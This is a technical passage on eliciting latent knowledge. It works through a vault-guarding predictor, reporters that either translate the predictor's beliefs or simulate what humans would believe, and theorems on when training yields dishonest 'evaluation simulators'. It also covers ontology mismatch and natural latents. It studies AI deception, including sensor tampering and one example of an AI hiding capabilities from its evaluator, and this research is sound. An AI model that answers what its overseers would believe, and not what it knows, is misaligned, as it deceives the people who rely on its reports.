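| Plan $x$, label "gone" from someone who knows | 0.15 | 6.48 |

When every training episode resembles the top row, the two reporters have equal loss, so the learning procedure determines which one training produces. For example, gradient descent may reach one more easily than the other. If the training data includes mistaken labels like the one in the middle row, and the mistakes follow the pattern of human error, they favor the human simulator because it reproduces them.

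Many other reporters would have the same loss as these two. No training episode involves $x$, so a reporter could put the chance of a replay under $x$ at 0.3, or any other number, and still fit the labels perfectly. These two differ from the rest because each has a source for its number, one in the predictor's inference and the other in the way the labelers reason. Christiano and colleagues leave aside contrived reporters, such as one that says "banana" if the year is 2022 and otherwise answers correctly. They expect the usual techniques for discouraging needless complexity in a trained model to prevent these.

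Some proposals in ARC's contest rewarded reporters whose answers vary more, presumably because a human simulator's answers depend on so little. The objection in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a less contrived rival, a reporter that uses the predictor's hidden state only as a source of randomness. It picks one possible world at random, according to the human simulator's probabilities, and answers for that world. For $x$ and a reassuring video, it would pick a world with the diamond in place about 998 times in 1,000. On questions where the human is less sure, its answers would vary a good deal but still be unrelated to what the predictor had inferred.

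### How much a wrong label matters

If a reporter's training set contained 10,000 ordinary episodes and one night of plan $x$ that a human had wrongly labeled "present", the direct translator and the human simulator would do equally well on the ordinary episodes, and the mislabeled night would favor the human simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky treats such labeling errors as the main obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues cite him on this point, but their report mostly assumes that the labels contain no such errors.

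They argue that even perfect labels wouldn't settle the matter, as the tie shows. If a learning procedure did favor the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would presumably still do so with a small number of errors, so it makes sense to find out first how many. For instance, a procedure that needed only 10,000 episodes could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The argument seems right, but it depends on finding such a procedure, and they haven't found one.

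They also describe ways to reduce the errors. The developers could penalize a reporter only for answers that a human confidently judges to be worse than some alternative, so that the direct translator isn't penalized when the human is unsure. They could train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong. This could leave the human undecided about most nights, as long as she could be sure about enough of the others, perhaps to within one chance in a billion. If a few mislabeled nights decided which reporter training produced, their influence on it would be unusually large, so the developers might be able to find them automatically and discard or relabel them.

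In the vault example, the AI critic would have to say something like "this sequence may switch the feed to a recording". Christiano and colleagues expect this to be easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and the human's judgment. The human would then withhold her label for $x$, which removes the middle row of the loss table, but the top row and the tie remain.

### Labels from the person who did it

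To break the tie, the developers need labels like the one in the bottom row of the loss table. Christiano and colleagues propose having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the other humans watching, and then label the episodes herself, since she knows whether she started a replay.

Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person might think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around 9. An observer studying the plan thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator labels the episode "gone". A reporter that imitates the observer incurs a loss of 6.48 on that episode, while the direct translator incurs a loss of 0.15, assuming the predictor has detected weakness 9.

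This defeats the human simulator described so far, but not a more thorough one. The operator and the observer have the same net, and the observer would have agreed if she had thought of weakness number 9. So the breaker in ARC's game proposes a reporter that makes the best inference it can in the human's net, checking for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter also assigns a high probability to a replay and matches the operator's labels. It fails later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that relies on a fact the human's net doesn't contain. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the fact is a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person.

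The human's 0.001 for plan $x$ could therefore have two explanations. She may know enough to work out that $x$ starts a replay but not have done so, in which case labels from a better-placed human can expose a reporter that copies her. Or she may know nothing relevant to whether $x$ starts a replay. In that case no human's labels contain the information, and the reporter that reasons as well as possible from human knowledge gives the same 99.8 percent.

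### A single entry in a single table

The two nets have the same variables, arrows and probabilities, except for the chance of a replay under $x$. The human knows what a camera, a recording and a diamond are, and would understand at once if told that $x$ will probably start a replay. So the human simulator can fail even when the predictor has no concepts that are alien to people. Friedl and colleagues also give the agent and its environment the same set of variables when they prove a general version of the result.

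This simplicity also makes the example a weak test of a clever builder. If the human lacks only one number, an AI assistant might find it and tell her, and once she has changed 0.001 to 0.9, a reporter that simulates her will give the honest answer. ARC rules out this reply by assuming that the human's net in its test cases already includes everything people could learn with AI help on the available computing budget, and that the predictor's net still reflects features of the world missing from the human's net. ARC also lets the two nets have quite different variables, so the human's tables may have no entry to correct.

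## What causal diagrams prove about the two reporters

In the numerical example, training could not separate the direct translator from the human simulator, but the example covered only one vault and used invented probabilities. In their June 2026 impossibility paper, Friedl and colleagues show that training fails in the same way in a large class of problems. They restate ELK using causal influence diagrams, which add an agent and its reward to a Bayes net.

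A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes have probability tables, as in any Bayes net. The agent supplies the table for a decision node. This table is the agent's policy, and it gives the probability of each choice for everything the agent might observe. A utility node gives the reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the variable at the other end before it chooses. The other arrows represent cause and effect.

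### The vault as an influence diagram

We can draw the vault this way by keeping the variables from the numerical example, treating the predictor and reporter together as the agent, and making the reporter's answer the decision. The human's label becomes a chance node called the verdict.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from | Do the developers observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Chance | None | Yes |
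| Replay | Chance | Plan | No |
| Diamond | Chance | Replay | No |
| Footage | Chance | Replay, diamond | Yes |
| Question | Chance | None | Yes |
| Answer | Decision | Plan, footage, question | Yes |
| Verdict | Chance | Plan, footage, question | Yes |
| Reward | Utility | Answer, verdict | Yes |

The replay and the diamond are latent for the developers. No arrow runs from either of them to the reward, because the developers can calculate the reward only from things they observe. If an arrow ran from the diamond to the reward, they could check whether the diamond was there and would have little need for a reporter. The diamond still affects the reward indirectly, through the footage and then the verdict, but a replay interferes with that route.

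The arrows can differ between episodes. When the trusted operator labels a night, an arrow runs from the replay to the verdict, because she knows whether she started a replay. Friedl and colleagues draw a similar pair of diagrams for an AI that predicts whether code is correct. A human engineer can tell whether ordinary snippets are correct, but not adversarial ones with subtle faults, so the diagram for adversarial snippets has no arrow from correctness to her verdict.

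### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams for the same situation, one for how the environment really works and one for how the agent represents it. Suppose the question is about a variable $Y$. The answer $y$ is truthful if $Y$ really has the value $y$. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given its observations $o$:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_{\text{AI}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every value } \hat{y}.$$

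For plan $x$ and footage that shows a diamond, the predictor gave a 14 percent chance that the diamond was there. The honest answer is therefore "gone", which is false on about 14 such nights in 100. This definition of honesty ignores how confident the agent is, so an agent that put the chance at 49 percent would give the same honest answer as one that put it at 1 percent. Friedl and colleagues chose plain assertions partly because language models mostly make them when they talk to people.

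An honest answer can be untrue because the agent lacks information or because its model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two honest football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, but this time they are wrong about an offside. Nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules them and gets the call wrong.

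Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of error. The agent's observations must determine $Y$, meaning that the true model gives one value a probability of 1. The agent must also be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not following the best policy, and this must be low enough under a wide range of changes to the chance nodes' tables. Under these conditions, the agent's best guess about $Y$ is always right, and its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

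The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent with such low regret must have learned nearly correct tables. Errors in the tables add up along the chain of variables leading to $Y$, and conditioning on the observations adds more error, but the total stays proportional to the regret. Once the total is below one half, the agent gives the true value more than half of its probability, so the true value must be its best guess. Conditioning involves dividing by the probability of the observation, so rarer observations require lower regret. This matters for a vault because dangerous nights are presumably rare.

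Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover the numerical example, because even the correct model gives a 14 percent chance that the diamond is there. But developers who could reward true answers wouldn't need the theorem. If a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0, the agent's expected reward is 0.86 for "gone" and 0.14 for "present", so it does best by answering honestly. However, on such a night the developers can't tell which answer is true.

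### Mistakes that an agent can learn

In the diagram, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would give. ARC's human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person, but the evaluator could also be another AI or an automatic test.

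The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the training set includes many nights of plan $x$, and the evaluator labels them "present" whenever the footage shows a diamond. The agent's best guess about the verdict is then "present", while its best guess about the diamond is "gone". If an evaluator instead knows the truth but randomly presses the wrong one of two buttons one time in ten, her mistakes aren't learnable, because the most probable verdict still matches the most probable truth.

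By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every training condition. (A condition is a version of the diagram with some of its tables replaced, such as one in which the building always carries out $x$.) The proof is short. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so on nights of plan $x$ its optimal answer is "present". This answer is dishonest because the agent's own best guess is "gone".

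The step about the agent's own best guess needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake about $x$ as the human and puts the chance of a replay at 0.001. It also answers "present" on all these nights and earns the maximum possible reward, but it is honest because it doesn't know any better. Friedl and colleagues exclude this agent by citing their earlier result on best guesses, which requires observations that settle the question and low regret under changes that may go well beyond the training conditions. The argument works with these requirements added, but it then applies only to agents whose beliefs are more accurate than their labels.

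Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer affects nothing except the reward. This assumption holds while the developers train the reporter on recorded nights, but fails once the search uses the answers to choose plans, because the answers then affect what happens to the diamond.

### Why perfect labels leave the tie in place

In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but makes some under at least one condition outside training. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the evaluation simulator.

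The proof compares two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable value of $Y$, and the other rewards it for matching the evaluator's verdict. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies are optimal for both goals, so you can't tell from the training record which goal an agent has. An agent that has a correct model of the environment and tries to match the verdict under all conditions is optimal throughout training. But when plan $x$ comes up later, it answers "present", even though "gone" is about six times as probable under its own model. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

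By the formal definition, a training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. So if the evaluation simulator is among the robustly capable agents, training may output it. The substantive part of the proof is showing that such a simulator exists whenever the evaluator is fallible outside training, and that error-free labels don't exclude it. The same reasoning also allows training to output an honest agent.

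The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because a strategy could use only behaviour and still favour the honest agent, for example through a bias in the learning algorithm.

An agent's behaviour in training can be consistent with more than one set of beliefs, as well as more than one goal. Friedl and colleagues vary the goal of a misgeneralising agent whose model is correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) keeps the goal fixed and varies the model instead. In its example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, and the developers then want to use it on people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the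 earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment would work for 20 percent of the new patients and the second for 80 percent; in the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The AI's choice of treatment depends on which model it has learned, and the developers can't tell this from its past behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues also derive bounds on how much the choice can vary. These bounds sometimes rule out an option, particularly when the new condition was already common in training, so behaviour gives some information about untested cases. For the vault, it would probably give little information about plans unlike any in the training set.

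### How likely is the simulator?

Theorem 5.2 contains no probabilities, so it leaves open how often training would produce the evaluation simulator.

There is some reason to expect better than even odds of getting the honest reporter. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points out, networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler functions first. If a model already represents the truth in a simple way, it may learn to report the truth before it learns a complicated copy of its evaluator. In experiments where strong models learned from weaker models' labels, the strong models corrected some of the errors, which fits this idea, but they kept others. A simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for a lot of flawed feedback at once, so training favors it, much as one would expect from Theorem 5.1.

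*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also includes a small experiment whose outcome depended on chance. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned 0.5 to 1.5 times the reward for correctly rejecting it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which each prompt described. The test prompts described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a description the model had never seen in training. In six of nine runs that differed only in their random seed, the model learned to follow the descriptions closely, while in the other three it kept the original model's habit of agreeing. On average, it accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions.

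This is an easier problem than ELK because the reward already favored accuracy with the less suggestible evaluators. Even so, the same training strategy produced two kinds of agent, and the developers could not have predicted which kind a given run would produce.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability of a bad outcome. They propose a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements and learns from a fixed dataset, so that training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, even with a safety check on its outputs.

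All possible predictors can be sorted into bands with similar loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. At any point in training, the fraction in every band is then at most $C \times R$, so the overall probability of a dangerous predictor has the same bound. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training can raise that fraction at most a thousandfold, the bound is one in a million.

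Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ in practice. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their illustration, harm occurs only if a safety check on a chatbot misses 10,000 separate danger signs. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make them all.

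The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the assumption would be badly wrong for a human simulator. The simulator's errors all follow from one rule, so they don't require 10,000 coincidences. Training on human writing might also make that rule easy to learn, which would increase $C$. To counter this, Bengio and colleagues would record most text as claims somebody made, and treat the truth of each claim as a separate variable for the predictor to estimate. They say this only partly mitigates the ELK problem, since a network might have beliefs it cannot express in sentences.

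### What the definitions leave out

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from conditions to policies. Two networks that behave identically under all conditions are therefore the same agent, even if only one answers from the predictor's inferred variables. The training data likewise include only conditions, policies, observed variables and rewards. The theorems don't cover feedback based on a network's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which examine those internals, as a direction for practical work.

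A strategy outside the theorem's scope can still fail. For example, the developers could penalize any reporter that would work with many different predictors, since a human simulator makes little use of the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that first tests whether the predictor is working as expected. The test makes the reporter depend on one predictor but doesn't make its answers more honest.

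The theorems also assume that every question clearly refers to a variable that the agent's diagram shares with the true one. The definition of honesty depends on this assumption, because an agent with no node for the diamond has no most probable value to report. Friedl and colleagues leave out questions about causal structure, which might include some of ARC's questions about why something looks the way it does.

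The main text assumes that the evaluator has a correct model and lacks only observations. The human in the numerical example has an incorrect model, but the proofs still apply to her because they use only the probability of each verdict, however she reaches it.

Friedl and colleagues point to *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) for a way to represent the human's reasoning as well. That paper gives each party its own diagram and its own beliefs about the other party's diagram. In one of its examples, a human checks whether an AI reports its capabilities truthfully. The AI wrongly believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities and that she can learn its capability only from its report. It may therefore hide a high capability that she can already see. Separate diagrams would let a predictor and its owners use different variables,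 but someone would still have to work out which variables in one diagram correspond to "the diamond" in the other.

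## When the predictor's concepts do not match the human's

In the numerical example and in the theorems about causal diagrams, the predictor and the human use the same variables. Somebody could in principle supply any number or observation the human lacks. It is much less clear what to do if the predictor's net contains variables that no human has thought of, or has no variable for the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues reach the case of mismatched concepts while trying to avoid it. Their builder tries three times to get labels from better-informed humans, so that the labels cover more kinds of tampering. Each time, the breaker finds a bad reporter that fits the new labels.

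### Three attempts to enlarge the human's net

The first attempt uses the trusted operator's labels, which a reporter can match by checking the human's net for all 100 software weaknesses. Perfect inference would be infeasible in general. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an observer with exactly the same knowledge would need an impossibly long time to decrypt. But the breaker's reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts innocent-looking footage, it has presumably found the weakness, and the reporter can find it too. If the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer.

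This reporter fails when the building exploits a property of transistors that the human's net doesn't contain. An operator who carried out such a plan would most likely have stumbled on it, so a simulation of her would be as surprised as anyone else and would call the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues admit that a careful model might find a likelier explanation for the plan, for example that somebody had killed the operator and a cleverer AI had taken over. They still think training could plausibly produce a reporter that simulates the accident, because nothing so improbable ever happens in the training data.

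The builder next proposes teaching the humans about transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for every way people improve their nets, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they imagine AI assistants that speed it up. Training such assistants safely is an open problem. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification split a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check each one. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that this works. An operator who has learned about the transistor effect can then use it in a plan and label the night correctly, while a reporter that relies only on the original human net gets that label wrong.

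The breaker replies that there is no obvious reason why gradient descent and science should need the same amount of computing to reach the same facts. Gradient descent can pick up the transistor effect because doing so improves the forecasts, whereas science has to proceed by steps that people understand. Suppose, with invented figures, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computing and the owners have another 10 for assistants and a reporter. If the assistants need 500 units to discover and explain the transistor effect, the best human net the owners can build won't include it. A reporter that reasons from this net will match every label and still miss the attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might take far less computing to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

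This attack depends on ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive, meaning that it takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. When a reader asked whether unlimited computing power would make AI-assisted science a solution, someone replying for ARC guessed that it still wouldn't work without a lot more effort, though the counterexamples became stranger and less obvious. Christiano and colleagues would also let the builder argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make that argument.

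In the last attempt, called imitative generalization, the humans adopt whichever net forecasts best, even if they could never have discovered it. The developers train a model to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting each possible change to the human's net. They then search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. Ideally, the resulting net would contain the new facts about transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

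The best net may have no node for "diamond". The humans could then forecast the footage extremely well but have no way to label an episode "present" or "gone". It would be at least as bad if the net kept a node named "diamond" but changed what it stood for, since the humans might go on labeling without noticing the change.

Christiano and colleagues argue that people may still be able to understand a net that they couldn't have found. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that renders the result as video. Discovering that code might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects might take only a few years if the right correspondence is obvious once somebody finds it. However, ARC wants a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence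 for any net they might receive, and it doesn't have one. If the developers just search for a reporter that fits the labels, they may get the human simulator again.

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the task is to find that correspondence. In its prize announcement, ARC says that all its counterexamples rest on a mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human's. ELK also includes predictors that do something more complicated, such as running a learning process of their own. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification was 50 percent of the remaining difficulty or 5 percent.

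### Finding the diamond by searching every position

Some mismatches are easy to handle. In the earlier example, the direct translator goes through the predictor's nodes for each position $(x, y, z)$ until it finds the diamond, and sets the human's node to the option that covers that position. It does this, without using the footage, for every world to which the predictor gives some probability, then adds up the probabilities of the worlds that give the same result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor gives the diamond a probability of 0.10 of being on its pedestal, 0.04 of being on the floor behind the pedestal, 0.56 of being in a robber's pack in the doorway, and 0.30 of being in the same pack two streets away. The human's node then gets 0.14 for "inside the SmartVault" and 0.86 for "inside a robber's pack".

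It is so short partly because "diamond" is one of the values that the predictor's nodes can take. If the nodes recorded only kinds of atom, the search would need a test for carbon atoms in a diamond's crystal structure. That test is still manageable and would even reject a glass copy. Choosing the human's option would be harder, because the procedure would also have to find the robber, and nobody has a short definition of a robber in terms of atoms.

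### Physics, sociology and disorder

A predictor that reasons about atoms has a lower-level ontology than its owners do. Christiano and colleagues describe humans who think in terms of rigid bodies, simple fluids and "complicated stuff", and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms and empty space. In another example, the humans might know today's particle physics while the AI describes everything as vibrating strings. Such cases make good simplified examples, but ARC doesn't think they are very likely. ARC would expect such a case to be unusually tractable, because scientists could work out how the new structures make up the old ones, which might even take fewer resources than gradient descent. The right translation would probably also be fairly easy to pick out.

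The AI's concepts can also be at a higher level than the human's. An AI might make long-range forecasts from principles about the spread of ideas that don't include what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive predictions about individuals from these principles, and the AI ought to be good at forecasting what people say. The danger is that a reporter attached to such a model could learn to produce what a person would say about someone's beliefs, because the model already predicts speech well and has no ready-made variable for the beliefs themselves.

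ARC worries most, by far, about predictors whose concepts are neither lower-level nor higher-level than the human's. Such a predictor's reasoning might not use anything a human would recognize as an abstraction. ARC suggests that it could consist of rules of thumb about how to think that are entangled with beliefs about particular things, or of a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Mostly, ARC fears structures that we have no words for. It supports this concern with the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognize some of the computation but much of it remained obscure.

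That is thin support, since a computation that nobody has explained may still have a simple explanation. Christiano and colleagues grant as much. They consider it plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident. The fear is also hard to argue about on paper, because any mismatch that somebody can describe clearly is probably not one of the worst. (What researchers have found inside trained networks is better evidence.)

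### Equal forecasts from different variables

The prize announcement assumes that there is a way to map between the two nets. The quality of their forecasts can't prove this, because two models can predict the same things equally well without containing the same variables in any form, as the example of a coin and an urn shows.

The coin has an unknown bias $\theta$, the chance that it lands heads, and every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The urn, known as a Pólya urn, starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". At each step, somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same kind. Here is what each model contains as the results heads, heads, tails, heads come in:

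| Results so far | Coin: relative weight on each bias $\theta$ | Urn: heads balls, tails balls | Chance of heads next, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1$ | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads | $\theta$ | 2, 1 | 2/3 |
| Heads, heads | $\theta^2$ | 3, 1 | 3/4 |
| Heads, heads, tails | $\theta^2(1-\theta)$ | 3, 2 | 3/5 |
| Heads, heads, tails, heads | $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ | 4, 2 | 4/6 |

The two models agree about every possible sequence, however long. Both give a sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails the probability

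$$\int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^t \, d\theta = \frac{h!\,t!}{(h+t+1)!},$$

which is 1/20 for the sequence in the table. Yet the urn has no variable for the bias. After four draws it contains four heads balls and two tails balls, with no uncertainty about that, whereas the coin model still spreads its belief over a whole range of biases. No amount of data on the flips could tell us which model a forecaster was using. If someone asked the urn forecaster for the coin's true bias, it would have nothing to read the answer from except the results so far.

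Statisticians have long warned against treating the variables in a model as things in the world. In a 1984 passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Brian Everitt asks whether latent variables are fact or fiction, and answers that they will "never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables" and what the model specifies. He was writing about factor analysis, in which a researcher finds that several test scores rise and fall together and names the common factor "verbal ability". The warning also applies to a variable for the diamond, even though an owner can pick the diamond up, because the predictor's training rewards only forecasts of footage. Such a variable will appear in the predictor's net if it helps with those forecasts, but other variables might help just as much.

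### Matching the nets by their structure

Even without a guarantee, one could look for the map under which the two nets behave most alike. In 2011, de Blanc proposed this for an agent that replaces its own ontology. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. After switching to quantum physics, it may have no variable for atoms, in which case its goal is no longer well defined.

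His method looks for two maps, one from new states to old ones and one back. To test a pair of maps, one translates a new state into the old ontology, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The same has to hold in the other direction, and the two ontologies should predict similar sensor readings. A computer searches for the maps with the smallest total error. Computer scientists call this kind of two-way imitation bisimulation.

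De Blanc tried his method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, but it turns out to have five. In the best of ten searches, both ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, so the goal carried over. The middle position, which had no counterpart, mapped to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

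The method has a worse problem in the vault. Suppose tampering makes the sensors look exactly as they would if the diamond were safe, and nothing that happens later reveals the tampering. A map that sends this state to "the diamond is safe" has almost no error, because the human's model predicts the same readings for a safe diamond. Mapping the state to "the sensors are faulty" would produce more error. Christiano and colleagues make this objection, and it seems decisive for such cases, since the method favors the answers a human simulator would give.

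### When a translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which of one agent's variables are guaranteed to translate into another agent's concepts, whatever those concepts are. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. Each latent must satisfy mediation, which means that given the latent, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, for any latent Bob might use.

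She has that guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be determined from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you almost no information about the details of a distant chunk.

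The conditions are sufficient to make Alice's latent a function of Bob's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Alice can compute her latent from either of them, and both computations always give the same value. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent. This is allowed, since someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ from being told $X_1$ again. The guarantee then holds only if Alice's latent is a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well.

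According to a comment on *Natural Latents*, this second argument works only because the guarantee covers every possible Bob. A variable that isn't natural can still translate into the net of one particular predictor, as the diamond did in the numerical example, where the two nets had the same variables.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the result that allows for error. They measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

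Their worked example uses the same coin, with every bias equally likely, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000. The latent is the side that comes up more often in a batch. One batch nearly always reveals which side is more frequent in the other, except when the coin is close to fair, and the average remaining uncertainty is only 0.058 bits. Any latent that mediates between the two batches must therefore determine the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

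This also explains what the urn and the coin have in common. After 1,000 draws, the contents of the urn mediate between the first batch and the second. If the urn holds 701 heads balls and 301 tails balls, we can safely say that the coin favors heads, although the urn model has no variable for bias. The coin's exact bias doesn't translate, because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03.

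### Whether the diamond qualifies

In the vault, the problem is redundancy. Suppose the latent is whether the diamond is present, and the later footage is one of the observables. With the probabilities from the numerical example, the predictor's uncertainty about the diamond under the ordinary plan falls from 0.29 bits to 0.05 bits once the footage is seen. Under plan $x$, which will probably start a replay, it is 0.58 bits both before and after. A replay shows a diamond whether or not one is on the pedestal, so the footage provides almost no evidence about the real diamond. If the building feeds recordings to two cameras, both will reveal whether the screens show a diamond. That variable translates very well, but a human simulator already reports it.

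Alice and Bob could choose observables other than camera images, such as the state of the vault at nine o'clock and its state a minute later, which would both reveal whether the diamond was there. But the owners observe only footage of the vault. To use the vault's states as observables, they would need to agree with the predictor about the probabilities of those states and identify them in its net, which is a large part of what they wanted from a translation.

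The predictor and the human may also disagree about the footage. For plan $x$, the predictor assigns a reassuring video a probability of 0.994, and the human assigns it 0.941. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their agents make identical predictions about the relevant observables, but a predictor worth building will forecast some things better than its owners can. Their theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in these predictions.

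Ordinary noise also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the diamond is present on half of all nights, and each of two independent sensors is right nine times in ten. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the theorem bounds the translation error at 0.94 bits, when the uncertainty was only one bit to begin with. Grouping the data helps a lot, because the majorities of two groups of 100 independent readings would almost always agree. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping, but it relies on the sensors making independent mistakes, and tampering can make them all wrong together.

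Where the conditions do hold, they establish that a function exists but don't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. For ARC this is most of the problem, because the function used by the human simulator exists too, and training has to select the right one. The right function might also be extremely long.

An earlier version of the theory used latents that keep some randomness even when the observables are known, and its guarantees were weaker. The authors thought they had proved that wherever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, a stricter one does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof and calls the question open. The theorem about translation doesn't depend on this result, but without the result the stricter conditions may cover fewer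 cases than the authors had hoped.

Wentworth has also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on similar concepts. This is a claim about what minds actually learn, and the theorem doesn't prove it. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, formalizes several of the earlier proofs but criticizes the research program's progress and its relevance to alignment. Someone who thinks concepts depend on the observer can still accept the theorem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

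### Forcing the predictor to use human concepts

If a translation isn't guaranteed, the developers could try to train a predictor that is easy to translate. During the prize contest, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested to ARC that the loss include a term rewarding the predictor for having a human-compatible ontology. In his deliberately cartoonish version, the model scores higher if people find its internals easier and more interesting to study. A network with recognizable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concept.

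ARC's main reply was that the efficiency argument against AI-assisted science also applies to this proposal. The most accurate predictor for a given budget may be incomprehensible. In that case, developers who insisted on familiar concepts would get worse forecasts, and somebody less careful could outcompete them. ARC agreed that the idea might work in practice if the loss of accuracy was small and developers coordinated to avoid the more dangerous method, but it wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

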